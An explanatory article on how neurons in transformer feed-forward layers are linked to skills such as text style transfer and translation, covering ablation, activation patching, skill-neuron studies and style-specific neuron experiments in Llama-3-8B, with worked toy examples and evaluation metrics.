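# Neurons for style transfer and translation in language models

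## What is a neuron in a language model, and what would show that it carries a skill?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost all current models are transformers, and most of a transformer's parameters belong to small units called neurons. For about a decade, researchers have looked inside language models for neurons whose activity matches something a person could name, such as the "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a review was favourable. More recently, researchers have made the larger claim that single neurons, or small sets of them, carry whole skills, such as rewriting a text in another style or translating it. To judge that claim, readers need to know what a neuron does, how researchers score the two tasks, and which experiments can connect a neuron to a skill.

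### Inside a feed-forward layer

A transformer keeps a running vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. In each layer, the attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, and then the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) processes each token on its own. Both compute a new vector and add it to the running one. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary to get a score, and the words with the highest scores become the most probable next words.

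The neurons discussed here sit in the feed-forward layers. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the gated type that Llama and Qwen models use. Such a neuron has three lists of weights, each as long as the residual stream. It multiplies the incoming vector, entry by entry, with its gate weights and adds up the products, which gives one number. It does the same with its linear input weights, which gives another. The gate number then passes through a function called Swish, z / (1 + e^−z), which leaves large positive numbers almost as they are and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The product of the two results is the neuron's activation:

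activation = Swish(gate weights · x) × (input weights · x)

Here x is the residual stream after rescaling. The remaining list of weights is the output vector. The neuron multiplies this vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

The layer's neurons all do this in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of their contributions. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write this sum as m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , where each m is an activation and each v an output vector. Training fixes the output vectors, so only the activations change from token to token. A neuron can therefore only move the model's state along a single line, by varying amounts and in either direction. If the gate number is large and the linear input number is negative, the activation is negative and the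 neuron subtracts its output vector.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each feed-forward layer of the 8B model has 14,336 neurons. The model has 32 of these layers, for a total of 458,752 neurons.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy model's residual stream has three entries and equals (1, 2, 0.5) when it reaches a neuron. The neuron's gate number is 2, which Swish turns into 1.76, and its linear input number is 1.14, so the activation is their product, about 2. The neuron multiplies its output vector, (0.5, −0.5, 0), by 2 and adds the result, (1, −1, 0), to the stream, which becomes (2, 1, 0.5).

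Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "purchase" with the stored vector (1, 0, 1) and "buy" with (0, 1, 1). A word's score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities.

| Activation | Residual stream | Score of "purchase" | Score of "buy" | Probability of "purchase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (switched off) | (1, 2, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 27% |
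| 2 (normal) | (2, 1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 4 (doubled) | (3, 0, 0.5) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 95% |

Setting the activation to zero is called ablation, and here it makes the toy model choose the informal word. Raising the activation is called amplification. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, a neuron multiplies each word's weight in the final distribution by e raised to the activation times the dot product of the neuron's output vector and the word's vector. At an activation of 2, the neuron multiplies the weight of "purchase" by 2.7 and the weight of "buy" by 0.37.

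Researchers can use the same arithmetic to list the words that a single output vector favours most. One vector in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, favours "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for such patterns, and the students linked 37% of the top words in GPT-2's output vectors to a concept. The figure was 16% for random vectors with the same average and spread, so the patterns are real, but people also find a fair number in noise.

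A real model is more complicated than the toy. A neuron in layer 10 passes its contribution to 22 further layers, which can strengthen it, cancel it or use it for something else. Its effect on the text is therefore hard to derive from the weights, so researchers have to intervene on the neuron and measure how the text changes.

### The two tasks and their scores

Text style transfer means rewriting a text to change its style while keeping its content. Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, test it on six pairs of styles, including formal and informal, polite and impolite, and toxic and neutral. They use three common scores. Style accuracy is the share of outputs that a separate classifier assigns to the target style. For content, a network called LaBSE turns the original and rewritten sentences into vectors, and the score is their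 cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. For fluency, they compute perplexity under GPT-2, where lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means that GPT-2's predictions of each next token were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

Content, fluency and style scores don't mean much alone. When Lai and colleagues asked Llama 3 to make polite sentences impolite, 34% of the outputs were exact copies of the input. A copy gets a perfect content score and usually a good fluency score, even though the model has rewritten nothing. A style classifier may label a string of rude words impolite even if it is unreadable.

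The scores are also rough stand-ins for human judgement. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared them with human ratings of outputs from several models. On English sentiment transfer (turning positive statements into negative ones and back), classifier accuracy correlated at 0.51 with human ratings of style, cosine similarity at 0.54 with ratings of content, and GPT-2 perplexity at only 0.13 with ratings of fluency. On removing toxicity from English text, the correlations were 0.36, 0.28 and 0.06. A modest change in perplexity after someone switches off neurons is thus poor evidence that readers would notice a difference. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) discusses a further problem, which is that content scores ought to allow for the change that the task demands. A bad review cannot mean the same as the good one it came from, so a plain similarity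 score penalises the model for making the requested change.

Machine translation has older and better-tested measures. BLEU counts the words and short runs of words, usually up to four, that an output shares with a human reference translation, and penalises outputs that are too short. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of counting matches with an Italian sentence that means "We don't speak Italian" but is translated as "I don't speak Spanish". Two of the four words and one of the three word pairs match the reference, yet the translation gets both the speaker and the language wrong.

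COMET instead encodes the source, the output and the reference with a multilingual network and, after training on past human ratings, predicts the rating a human would give (*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, 2026). It can therefore give a good translation a high score even when its wording differs from the reference. Its advantage over BLEU varied by year in the Czech evaluations of *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025). On 2021 data, both measures ranked translation systems much as humans did, with correlations of 0.97 for COMET and 0.94 for BLEU. On 2022 data, the correlations were 0.93 for COMET and 0.54 for BLEU. However, in the 2025 comparison by Lavie and colleagues, some simpler reference-based measures beat the trained ones at scoring individual passages.

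Target-language accuracy is the share of outputs that are in the requested language. Lavie and colleagues list wrong output language among the problems that came with using general language models for translation. The measure is essential in neuron experiments because BLEU alone doesn't distinguish a model that has lost control of its output language from one that has lost the ability to translate. If a researcher switches off some neurons and the model, asked for Japanese, replies with a faithful paraphrase in English, BLEU collapses just as it would if the model had lost the meaning of the sentence.

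### Which experiments tie a neuron to a skill

Researchers say "this neuron carries the skill" based on evidence that varies widely in strength. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such findings into three levels from the theory of causation. The lowest is association (A occurs together with B), the next is intervention (changing A changes B on average), and the highest is the counterfactual (for this particular input, changing A would have changed B). Evidence at one level does not support a claim at the next, and in their view interpretability researchers often write as if it did.

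Selective activation shows an association between a neuron and a style. Lai and colleagues ran texts in two styles through Llama 3, ranked the neurons with positive activations for each style, and kept those that ranked at the top for only one. This procedure always returns some neurons, because some always rank highest. It also cannot distinguish recognising a style from producing it, because a language model processes the current token and predicts the next one in a single pass. A neuron that is active throughout a formal letter may respond to the letter's formality, or it may make a formal next word more likely.

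A neuron may even weaken the feature it responds to. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. Some neurons add to the residual stream roughly the direction they respond to, and these are common in the early and middle layers. Others remove that direction, and these tend to be more common in later layers. A late neuron that responds to formality could therefore make the text less formal, and a list of the texts that activate it would not show this.

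A neuron whose activation predicts the outcome of a task is more closely linked to the skill, but only by correlation. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) correlated activations with outside labels and with the model's own error on each example. In a small Qwen model, they found a neuron whose activation differed between multiplication questions that the last digit alone could settle and those that it could not. They call their results correlational and leave the causal question open. The neuron might cause the behaviour, or something earlier in the network might cause both.

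Causal evidence starts with removing the neuron's contribution, and the method of removal matters. Zero ablation, as in the toy example, sets the activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that zero has no special meaning for a neuron and that mean ablation, which substitutes the neuron's average activation over a set of texts, is somewhat more principled. They prefer activation patching, in which the experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, saves the activations, then runs it on a destination prompt and overwrites selected activations with the saved ones. If the source is "The Louvre is in" and the destination is "The Colosseum is in", the patch changes what the model has stored about the landmark and leaves the rest of the task alone. If the source is an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the patch changes the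 language instead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corrupted prompt and metric can change which components look important.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that zeroing neurons and replacing their activations can give very different results. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations barely varied. Their size was typically about 2.5 and changed by about 0.12 from question to question. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no sign that it held information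 about specific capitals such as Paris or Stockholm. An ablation result for "translation neurons" is open to the same doubt until someone also replaces their activations with values from another sentence or language pair.

A lack of damage is hard to interpret too, because some components take effect only when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, making an important component look minor. They also distinguish necessity from sufficiency. If a behaviour needs two components, breaking either one ruins it, but repairing only one in a run where both are broken does not restore it.

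Amplifying a neuron tests whether more activation brings more of the behaviour. Geva and colleagues increased the weight of only 10 output vectors in GPT-2 and reduced the toxicity of its text by almost half. Amplification gives direct evidence about whether neurons can produce a behaviour, as opposed to recognising it, but it doesn't establish that the model normally relies on them. In the toy model, any neuron whose output vector favours "purchase" will produce formal text if amplified enough, even if it is normally inactive. Amplification and ablation therefore test different things, and a claim that a neuron carries a skill needs both.

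All of these interventions need a comparison, because removing almost anything from a network does some harm. The usual comparison is a random control, which applies the same intervention to the same number of randomly chosen neurons, preferably from the same layers. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that mean ablation of the 1% of units most associated with a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, while mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the harm did not depend on which units were selected. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, found a much clearer contrast in Llama-3-8B. The model's internal states were more alike for sentences with the same meaning in two languages than for unrelated sentences. Switching off 1,000 selected neurons sharply reduced this gap, while switching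 off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it.

A set of neurons can pass a random control without being specific to one task. The 12 neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment passed easily, since random neurons had an effect of about zero. A set that the model needs for producing any coherent text would also pass, and removing it would damage translation along with everything else. Testing the effect on other tasks helps distinguish these cases. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. They identified the important parts of the model for each example and pooled those that recurred in at least half the examples of a task. When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, removing one task's set hurt other tasks about as much as its own. Sets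 of individual neurons were far more specific, but the neurons that mattered varied widely between examples of the same task. In the median case, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given example belonged to the task's shared set. The six tasks did not include style transfer or translation, so it is not yet known whether the pattern holds for them.

### One neuron or a thousand

Many of the results about style and language concern sets of neurons. Intervening on a thousand neurons in Llama-3-8B is a broad intervention, even though they are only 0.2% of the model's neurons. Each neuron has its own output vector, so a thousand of them can push the residual stream in up to a thousand independent directions out of 4,096. Lai and colleagues considered up to 10,000 neurons per style before they removed the overlap.

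If a set of neurons has an effect, its individual members don't necessarily have the same effect. In a further experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, including one that led from Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, to the answer, Scar, its villain. When he copied in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character, the model's answer changed from Scar to Simba. Twelve neurons have 4,096 possible subsets, few enough to test them all. Changing the Lion King answer took four well-chosen neurons in Qwen3-1.7B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For the other questions, the smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and six neurons. In Llama, the 12 neurons together changed the answer to 10 questions, and for 7 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. So when an experiment on a large set succeeds, a few neurons may produce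 nearly all of the effect, many may each contribute a little, or several groups may be interchangeable. Finding out which requires switching neurons off separately and in combination, and a thousand neurons have too many combinations to test them all.

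## Can a single neuron predict the answer to a task?

Switching off neurons one by one is slow, because every neuron needs its own runs of the model. Testing whether neurons predict an answer is much faster, because one run per example yields the activations of all neurons. Researchers can then look for neurons whose activations correlate with the right answers. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) found single neurons, which they named skill neurons, that classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable about as accurately as the whole model does. All their tasks were classification tasks, in which the answer is a label, and this limits what we can conclude about style transfer and translation.

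### The soft-prompt method

Wang and colleagues worked with RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model from 2019 trained to fill in masked words. They put a soft prompt, a series of trainable vectors that need not match any word, in front of each sentence. They trained 127 of these vectors until the model filled a masked position with "Positive" for favourable reviews and "Negative" for unfavourable ones. They kept the model's own weights frozen, so the training could change the activations of existing neurons but not create new ones.

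A neuron has a different activation at every token of a sentence, and it is unclear which one to use. The soft prompt also solves this problem, because its positions are the same for every sentence and attention heads carry information about the sentence to them.

For each neuron and each prompt position, Wang and colleagues computed the average activation over the training sentences and used it as a threshold. An activation above the threshold counts as the prediction "favourable", and one below it as "unfavourable". The share of correct predictions on held-out sentences is the neuron's accuracy. A neuron that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right, so the score treats them alike:

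predictivity = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

Suppose a neuron's average activation at some prompt position is 0.3. On ten new reviews, its activation exceeds 0.3 for one of the five favourable reviews and four of the five unfavourable ones. Its accuracy is 20% and its predictivity is 80%. The final score is the neuron's predictivity at its best prompt position, averaged over five soft prompts trained from different random starts. For tasks with three classes, Wang and colleagues split the decision into two yes-or-no questions, found the best neuron for each, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons' activations.

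The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last two columns are controls, one using an untrained, random soft prompt and the other using a model with random weights.

| Task | Guessing | Whole model | Top neuron | Top neuron, random prompt | Top neuron, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of review sentences (SST-2) | 50.0 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| Sentiment of full reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
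| Sentiment of tweets, three classes | 33.3 | 70.0 | 56.0 (several neurons) | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI, three classes) | 33.3 | 76.8 | 74.7 (several neurons) | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 50.0 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| Business or sports news (AG News) | 50.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 |
| Company or athlete (DBpedia) | 50.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 |

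On all five two-class tasks, a single neuron predicts the answer as well as the whole model does. Wang and colleagues conclude that the skills arose in pretraining, since the neurons of a random model do far worse on most tasks. This seems right for the easy topic tasks, where some neurons reach at least 96% accuracy even with a random prompt. The case is weaker for the harder tasks. On MNLI, training the prompt raises accuracy from 39.8% to 74.7%, and on tweets, the pretrained model with a random prompt does no better than the random model.

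A neuron might also match the whole model's accuracy because it merely passes on an answer that earlier layers have already worked out. Such a neuron would be right whenever the model is right. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the analysis and found that highly predictive neurons tend to sit in the upper layers, which is consistent with this explanation.

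### Does the model use these neurons?

Wang and colleagues added random noise to the neurons' activations, starting with the most predictive neurons and working down the ranking. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster than when they added noise to neurons in random order. The damage was also fairly specific to the task. Noise in the top neurons for film reviews hurt the classification of tweets more than noise in the top neurons for unrelated tasks did.

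This is causal evidence about growing groups of neurons. It doesn't show how much the model loses without its single best neuron, because Wang and colleagues considered it impractical to perturb every neuron individually. In another experiment, they kept only the top 2% of skill neurons active in the upper nine layers and fixed the rest at their average activations. After they trained a soft prompt on the reduced model, it scored 89.3% on SST-2 (down from 91.8%) and 70.0% on MNLI (down from 76.8%). A small share of the neurons is nearly enough for these tasks, at least with the attention heads and lower layers intact. However, Wang and colleagues did not run the same test with a random 2%, and the new prompt may have compensated for part of the loss.

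Ackermann and Ohmer confirmed that RoBERTa has skill neurons and found them in T5 as well. They then tested both models on adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to mislead a model, for instance with typos, synonyms or an added distracting sentence. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 45.3% on sentiment and from 87.1% to 37.2% on recognising duplicate questions. The neurons that were most predictive in RoBERTa on the ordinary data were no longer among the most predictive on the altered data. In T5, which coped somewhat better on two of the three data sets, the most predictive neurons largely stayed the same. This hints that robust performance goes together with stable skill neurons, though only two models were tested. The results also fit the idea that many of these neurons follow the model's answer, because such neurons would be wrong when the model is wrong.

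### Are skill neurons just word detectors?

A neuron could predict the sentiment of a review simply by reacting to words such as "awful". Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out partly by listing the words most closely related to each top neuron. They ranked the vocabulary twice, by the similarity between each word's vector and the neuron's weights and by the neuron's average activation on each word, and looked at both ends of each ranking. They judged that the words for the top SST-2 neuron "do not convey sentiments".

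Their own lists make this hard to accept. The words least similar to the SST-2 neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", and those with the lowest average activation include "repression", "illegal", "abusers" and "refuse". Most of these are negative, as we would expect if a neuron that is active on favourable reviews were a word detector. The top neuron for tweets has "Toxic" and "risks" at the bottom of one list and "Luck" and "Merit" at the top of another. But many of the other words are meaningless fragments, so the lists don't prove that the neurons are word detectors. A fair test would compare these lists with the same lists for random neurons, and the person counting the sentiment words wouldn't know which list is which. It would also help to test the neurons on sentences such as "not bad at all", whose sentiment differs from that of the individual words.

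The second test checked whether the neurons depend on the words the model gives as answers. A skill neuron might only make the model more likely to write "Positive", and have nothing to do with judging reviews. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the answer words with random ones and ranked the neurons again. Across all tasks, the rankings for five different random words had an average correlation of 0.87. This is good evidence that the rankings don't depend much on the answer word, but the test didn't address whether the neurons respond to individual words in the input.

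### Correlating neurons with other measures

Zhao and colleagues, who found the multiplication neuron described earlier, generalised the method in 2025. They replace the correct label with an auxiliary metric, which can be any number a researcher can attach to an example. They place 20 soft prompt vectors after the question in Qwen1.5-1.8B, record the activations at those positions and compute each neuron's correlation with the metric. They then read the examples on which the selected neurons are most and least active. If the metric is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, the method becomes a version of the original skill-neuron search.

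One experiment used questions and answers that GPT-4 had written to call for either spatial reasoning or a metaphor. The metric was 1 for spatial reasoning and 0 for metaphor, and the activations of the best neuron clearly separated the two groups. Because the soft prompt comes before the answer and Qwen processes text from left to right, the neuron can only reflect the question. It distinguishes the two kinds of request, regardless of how well the model fulfils them. One of the sample answers is poor. A ball is to the right of a box, which is on a table, but the answer places the ball to the right of the table.

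A second experiment used a data set built to expose a shortcut called lexical overlap, in which a model treats one sentence as following from another if it reuses the same words, as with "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor". The ten neurons most strongly associated with such examples had correlations of at least 0.43. A neuron at that threshold is a weak indicator, since it accounts for about 18% of the variation. The metric also marked examples by the shortcut they were designed to test, whether or not the model took it.

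Zhao and colleagues found the multiplication neuron by searching without labels, using the model's own error as the metric. When they read the questions on which the neuron was least active, they noticed that the last digit revealed the answer. This is probably the best use of the method, since it uncovered a shortcut that nobody had been looking for. But it also shows the risk that a neuron that correlates with success may respond to what makes a question easy and play no part in answering it.

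### Measuring a neuron's effect on the answer

A different group has tried to put a number on the effect itself. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, gave models questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of Japan. They shifted one neuron's activation in steps of 0.2, up to 10 in either direction, and recorded the probability of "Tokyo" each time. For small shifts the result was close to a straight line in most cases. Within a range of 2 in either direction, 97% of the sampled neurons in Llama-2-7B passed their test for linearity, as did 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The slope of the line is the neuron empirical gradient:

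change in probability ≈ gradient × change in activation

If raising an activation by 2 lifted the probability of "Tokyo" from 60% to 61%, the gradient would be 0.005. About half of the neurons had positive gradients and half had negative ones. Since measuring one gradient takes about 100 runs, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga developed a fast estimate based on the derivatives used to train models. In Llama-2-7B, the estimate takes 0.16 seconds and has a correlation of 0.81 with the measured gradients.

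Single neurons in large models have tiny effects. When the researchers shifted random neurons in Llama-2-7B by up to 0.5, the answer's probability changed significantly only if they shifted more than about 1,000 at once. Yet the neurons' gradients carry information about the right answer. For 22 multiple-choice tasks, the researchers treated each neuron's gradients as a vote for one of the options, and used training examples to find the neurons whose votes were most reliable. When the prompt included worked examples, accuracy on 18 of the 22 tasks peaked with 256 or fewer of Llama-2-7B's 352,256 neurons. Questions about facts and common sense tended to need more, up to 8,192.

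In a variant that used only the sign of the gradient, a single neuron was sometimes the best choice. On a fact-checking task, one neuron was right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the model's own answers. But one neuron was also the best choice on a task about the dates of events, where its accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing among four options.

Information about the right answer is spread over much of the network, not confined to 256 neurons. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga divided the model's neurons into groups of 64, from the most to the least reliable. Accuracy declined only gradually from group to group, and even the least reliable group beat guessing. A small set is enough to predict the answer because its members carry much of the same information.

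They also tested how much the selected neurons depend on the wording of the prompt, using a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing. New instructions or worked examples made little difference, but the neurons lost much of their accuracy when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b". This seems to contradict the label-word result of Wang and colleagues, but the methods differ. A gradient measures the effect on one answer word, so it depends partly on that word. Neurons selected by gradient may therefore have more to do with producing an answer in a certain form than with the skill behind it.

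How researchers select neurons matters even more when they intervene on them. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for "good" neurons, which raise the probability of the correct option, and "bad" ones, which lower it. They shuffled the options of each question to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. On four tasks, including sentiment and common-sense questions, they changed 100 neurons in Llama-2-7B, silencing good ones and doubling the activations of bad ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 51% of its original value. Doing the reverse raised it by 17%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best of several mixtures of good and bad neurons.

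For comparison, they applied the same treatment to 100 neurons chosen only for their high activations and to 100 random neurons. Both changes had almost no effect. High activation alone therefore did not identify the neurons that mattered. Researchers also select style-specific neurons by activation, but they compare activations between two styles.

### From labels to whole texts

A classification task requires one decision, which a threshold on one neuron's activation can make. A threshold can't produce a translation, because the model has to choose dozens of words in turn, each choice depends on the ones before it, and many different results are acceptable. The same neuron may matter for one word of the sentence and be irrelevant to the next. Wang and colleagues list the restriction to classification among the limitations of their work, and Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga leave generation to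 future work.

A researcher could try to close the gap with an auxiliary metric, for example by running a model on thousands of sentences, scoring the translations with COMET and looking for neurons that correlate with the score. But long sentences and rare words are harder to translate, so a neuron that responds to sentence length would predict the score quite well without contributing to the translation. The last-digit neuron suggests that this is a real risk. Similarly, in style transfer, a neuron that distinguishes formal from informal input would predict whether the model will make the text more or less formal, but wouldn't necessarily contribute to the rewriting.

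Most studies of generation have therefore switched neurons off without first testing what each one predicts, and they have used far larger sets. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, estimated how much the model's error on a task would change if each neuron in Llama-2-7B had an activation of zero. They then deactivated the top 10% for each task, about 35,000 neurons. On six generation tasks, including summarising news and turning data into sentences, the average score fell from 45.6 to 32.0, compared with 42.3 when a random 10% were deactivated. On six classification tasks, it fell from 87.7 to 76.0, compared with 84.8 for random neurons. When only the selected neurons could change during training, the average generation score rose from 19.8 to 37.0, compared with 22.5 for random neurons. The selected neurons clearly matter more than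 random ones, but selecting by error will also pick up neurons that the model needs for any fluent text. The results also come from deactivating or training a tenth of the neurons together, so they don't show whether a single neuron can predict the answer.

Neurons that respond to a kind of text may not help to write it. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) compared GPT-2's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on imitations by GPT-4. Switching off 50 of the neurons that best distinguished the two raised a score for literary style from 0.79 to 1.00, which suggests that the model didn't need them to write in a literary style. This is weak evidence, because the score relies on surface counts such as word length and commas, the generated texts come from three prompts, and the paper gives the largest difference between the two kinds of text as 1.4 standard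 deviations in one place and 3.12 in another.

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence on a related property, how story-like a text is. They rated texts from 1 to 5 on three aspects: characters who act and feel, a clear sequence of events, and a vivid world. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4,157 neurons (0.9% of the total) had average activations that correlated with these ratings at 0.5 or higher. They then switched off all of these neurons on texts they had not used to select them. The more story-like a text was, the more the model's predictions suffered, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.01 for random sets of the same size.

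They also asked the model to write stories and explanations about the same topics, such as a teacher, and had two other language models rate the results. Removing the 4,157 neurons lowered the ratings by 0.43 points for characters, 0.78 for events and 0.39 for the world, while removing random sets lowered them by less than 0.1. So these neurons, selected only because they respond to stories, also contribute moderately to writing them. Removing 1,211 sparse autoencoder features lowered the ratings more, by 1.0 to 1.5 points. These features are directions in the model's state that a separately trained network finds by re-expressing the state as a few active units.

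Removing the same neurons had almost no effect on how well the model chose the sensible ending of a short English story. Accuracy changed by 0.3 percentage points relative to removing random neurons, which is within the margin of error. This set of neurons affects how the model writes stories but matters little for understanding them, at least as this test measures it. Liu and colleagues make causal claims only about the sets as a whole, because testing the neurons individually would have taken too much computation.

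## Are there neurons for a writing style, and does switching them off help a model change style?

Liu and colleagues showed that neurons chosen for responding to stories also help a model write them. Lai and colleagues had tried something similar with writing styles in 2024. They looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that are highly active on text in one style but not in the opposite style, then switched off the neurons for the style the model was meant to change. The model became better at changing the style, but mostly by small margins. These neurons seem to make the model favour wording typical of a style, but there is little evidence that they give it the ability to rewrite a text.

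### Finding the neurons

Lai and colleagues used six public data sets, each with texts in two styles, such as formal and informal messages or Shakespeare's lines and modern English. The training sets range from 18,000 to 100,000 sentences. For each pair of styles, the selection had four steps:

1. Run the texts of one style through the model and keep the neurons with positive activations.
2. Rank these neurons by activation and keep the top k, where k is a multiple of 500 between 500 and 10,000. Lai and colleagues chose k by its results on separate validation data.
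3. Do the same for the other style.
4. Remove every neuron that is on both lists.

Suppose k is 4, the formal list contains neurons 7, 12, 30 and 41, and the informal list contains neurons 12, 30, 55 and 60. Removing the shared neurons, 12 and 30, leaves 7 and 41 as the formal neurons and 55 and 60 as the informal ones. The two sets always have the same size, because both lists start with k neurons and lose the same ones.

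The last step matters because two styles of English share most of their words and grammar. Lai and colleagues first tried other researchers' method for finding language-specific neurons. With that method, Chinese and English shared about 25% of their neurons, but Democratic and Republican texts shared nearly 95%. If the lists of 10,000 also overlapped by 95%, removing the shared neurons would leave 500 for each party. The final sets therefore hold hundreds or thousands of neurons, and nobody has tested these neurons individually.

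The procedure has some weaknesses. A neuron that ranks 9,900th on formal text and 10,100th on informal text counts as a formal neuron when k is 10,000, even though its ranks are nearly the same. When two lists are almost identical, many of the neurons that appear on only one may be borderline cases. The ranking also doesn't account for the length of each neuron's output vector, so a neuron with a high activation may still contribute little to the residual stream. And it leaves out neurons with large negative activations, which change the residual stream just as much.

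Most of the selected neurons are in the last few layers, especially the final one. Lai and colleagues conclude that these layers handle style. They may be right, but if activations are generally larger in late layers, ranking neurons by activation will favour late ones for any text. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) also locates most political neurons in the topmost layers, in Llama-3.1-8B and three other models. About 4.35% of all neurons responded to politics in general and only 0.65% to a particular political topic, which again suggests that related kinds of text mostly share their neurons.

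### What happens when the neurons are off

Lai and colleagues then set the selected activations to zero while the model rewrote test sentences. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a classifier assigned to the target style, with perplexity in brackets (lower is better). The "source" is the style of the original sentence.

| Neurons switched off | Informal to formal | Formal to informal | Impolite to polite | Polite to impolite |
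|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.00 (93) | 11.20 (88) | 79.50 (105) | 14.80 (92) |
| Source style | 80.53 (104) | 13.63 (97) | 80.06 (127) | 19.37 (105) |
| Target style | 76.25 (113) | 8.51 (106) | 65.50 (136) | 9.27 (113) |
| Both | 78.42 (108) | 9.27 (101) | 73.48 (131) | 10.36 (109) |

Switching off the source-style neurons raised accuracy in all four directions, but only the gain from polite to impolite is clearly larger than chance would produce. That gain is about 90 of the 2,000 test sentences. The gain from informal to formal is 0.53 points, or fewer than three of 500 sentences. Switching off the target-style neurons had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 14 points for making impolite sentences polite.

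Perplexity rose in every case, by 10% to 21% when the source-style neurons were off. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the model stringing together words of the target style without forming proper sentences. The human ratings in the first section showed that GPT-2 perplexity is a poor guide to fluency, so it is unclear whether readers would notice a change of this size.

Accuracy and perplexity are both better with both sets off (last row) than with only the target-style neurons off, even though the model has lost twice as many neurons. The harm therefore doesn't come simply from the number of missing neurons. The two sets apparently push the output in opposite directions, and switching off both restores some of the balance.

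### Adding contrastive decoding

To repair the fluency, Lai and colleagues changed how the model chooses each word. They adapted DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024 to make language models more factual. The calculation that turns the residual stream into word probabilities after the last layer also works after an earlier one, where it gives a provisional prediction. For each new token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, and gives every word a score:

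score = log (final probability / earlier probability)

The method excludes words with a low final probability, and softmax turns the scores of the rest into new probabilities. Each remaining word's new probability is therefore proportional to its final probability divided by its earlier one. Suppose the earlier layer gives "purchase" 10% and "buy" 30%, and the final layer gives them 40% and 30%. The ratios are 4 and 1, so if no other words remain, "purchase" gets 80% and "buy" gets 20%.

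DoLa compares the final layer with early ones. Lai and colleagues instead chose the comparison layer from the last four, where they had found most of the style neurons. This worked better, with 55.36% accuracy in turning toxic text into neutral text, compared with 49.25% using early layers.

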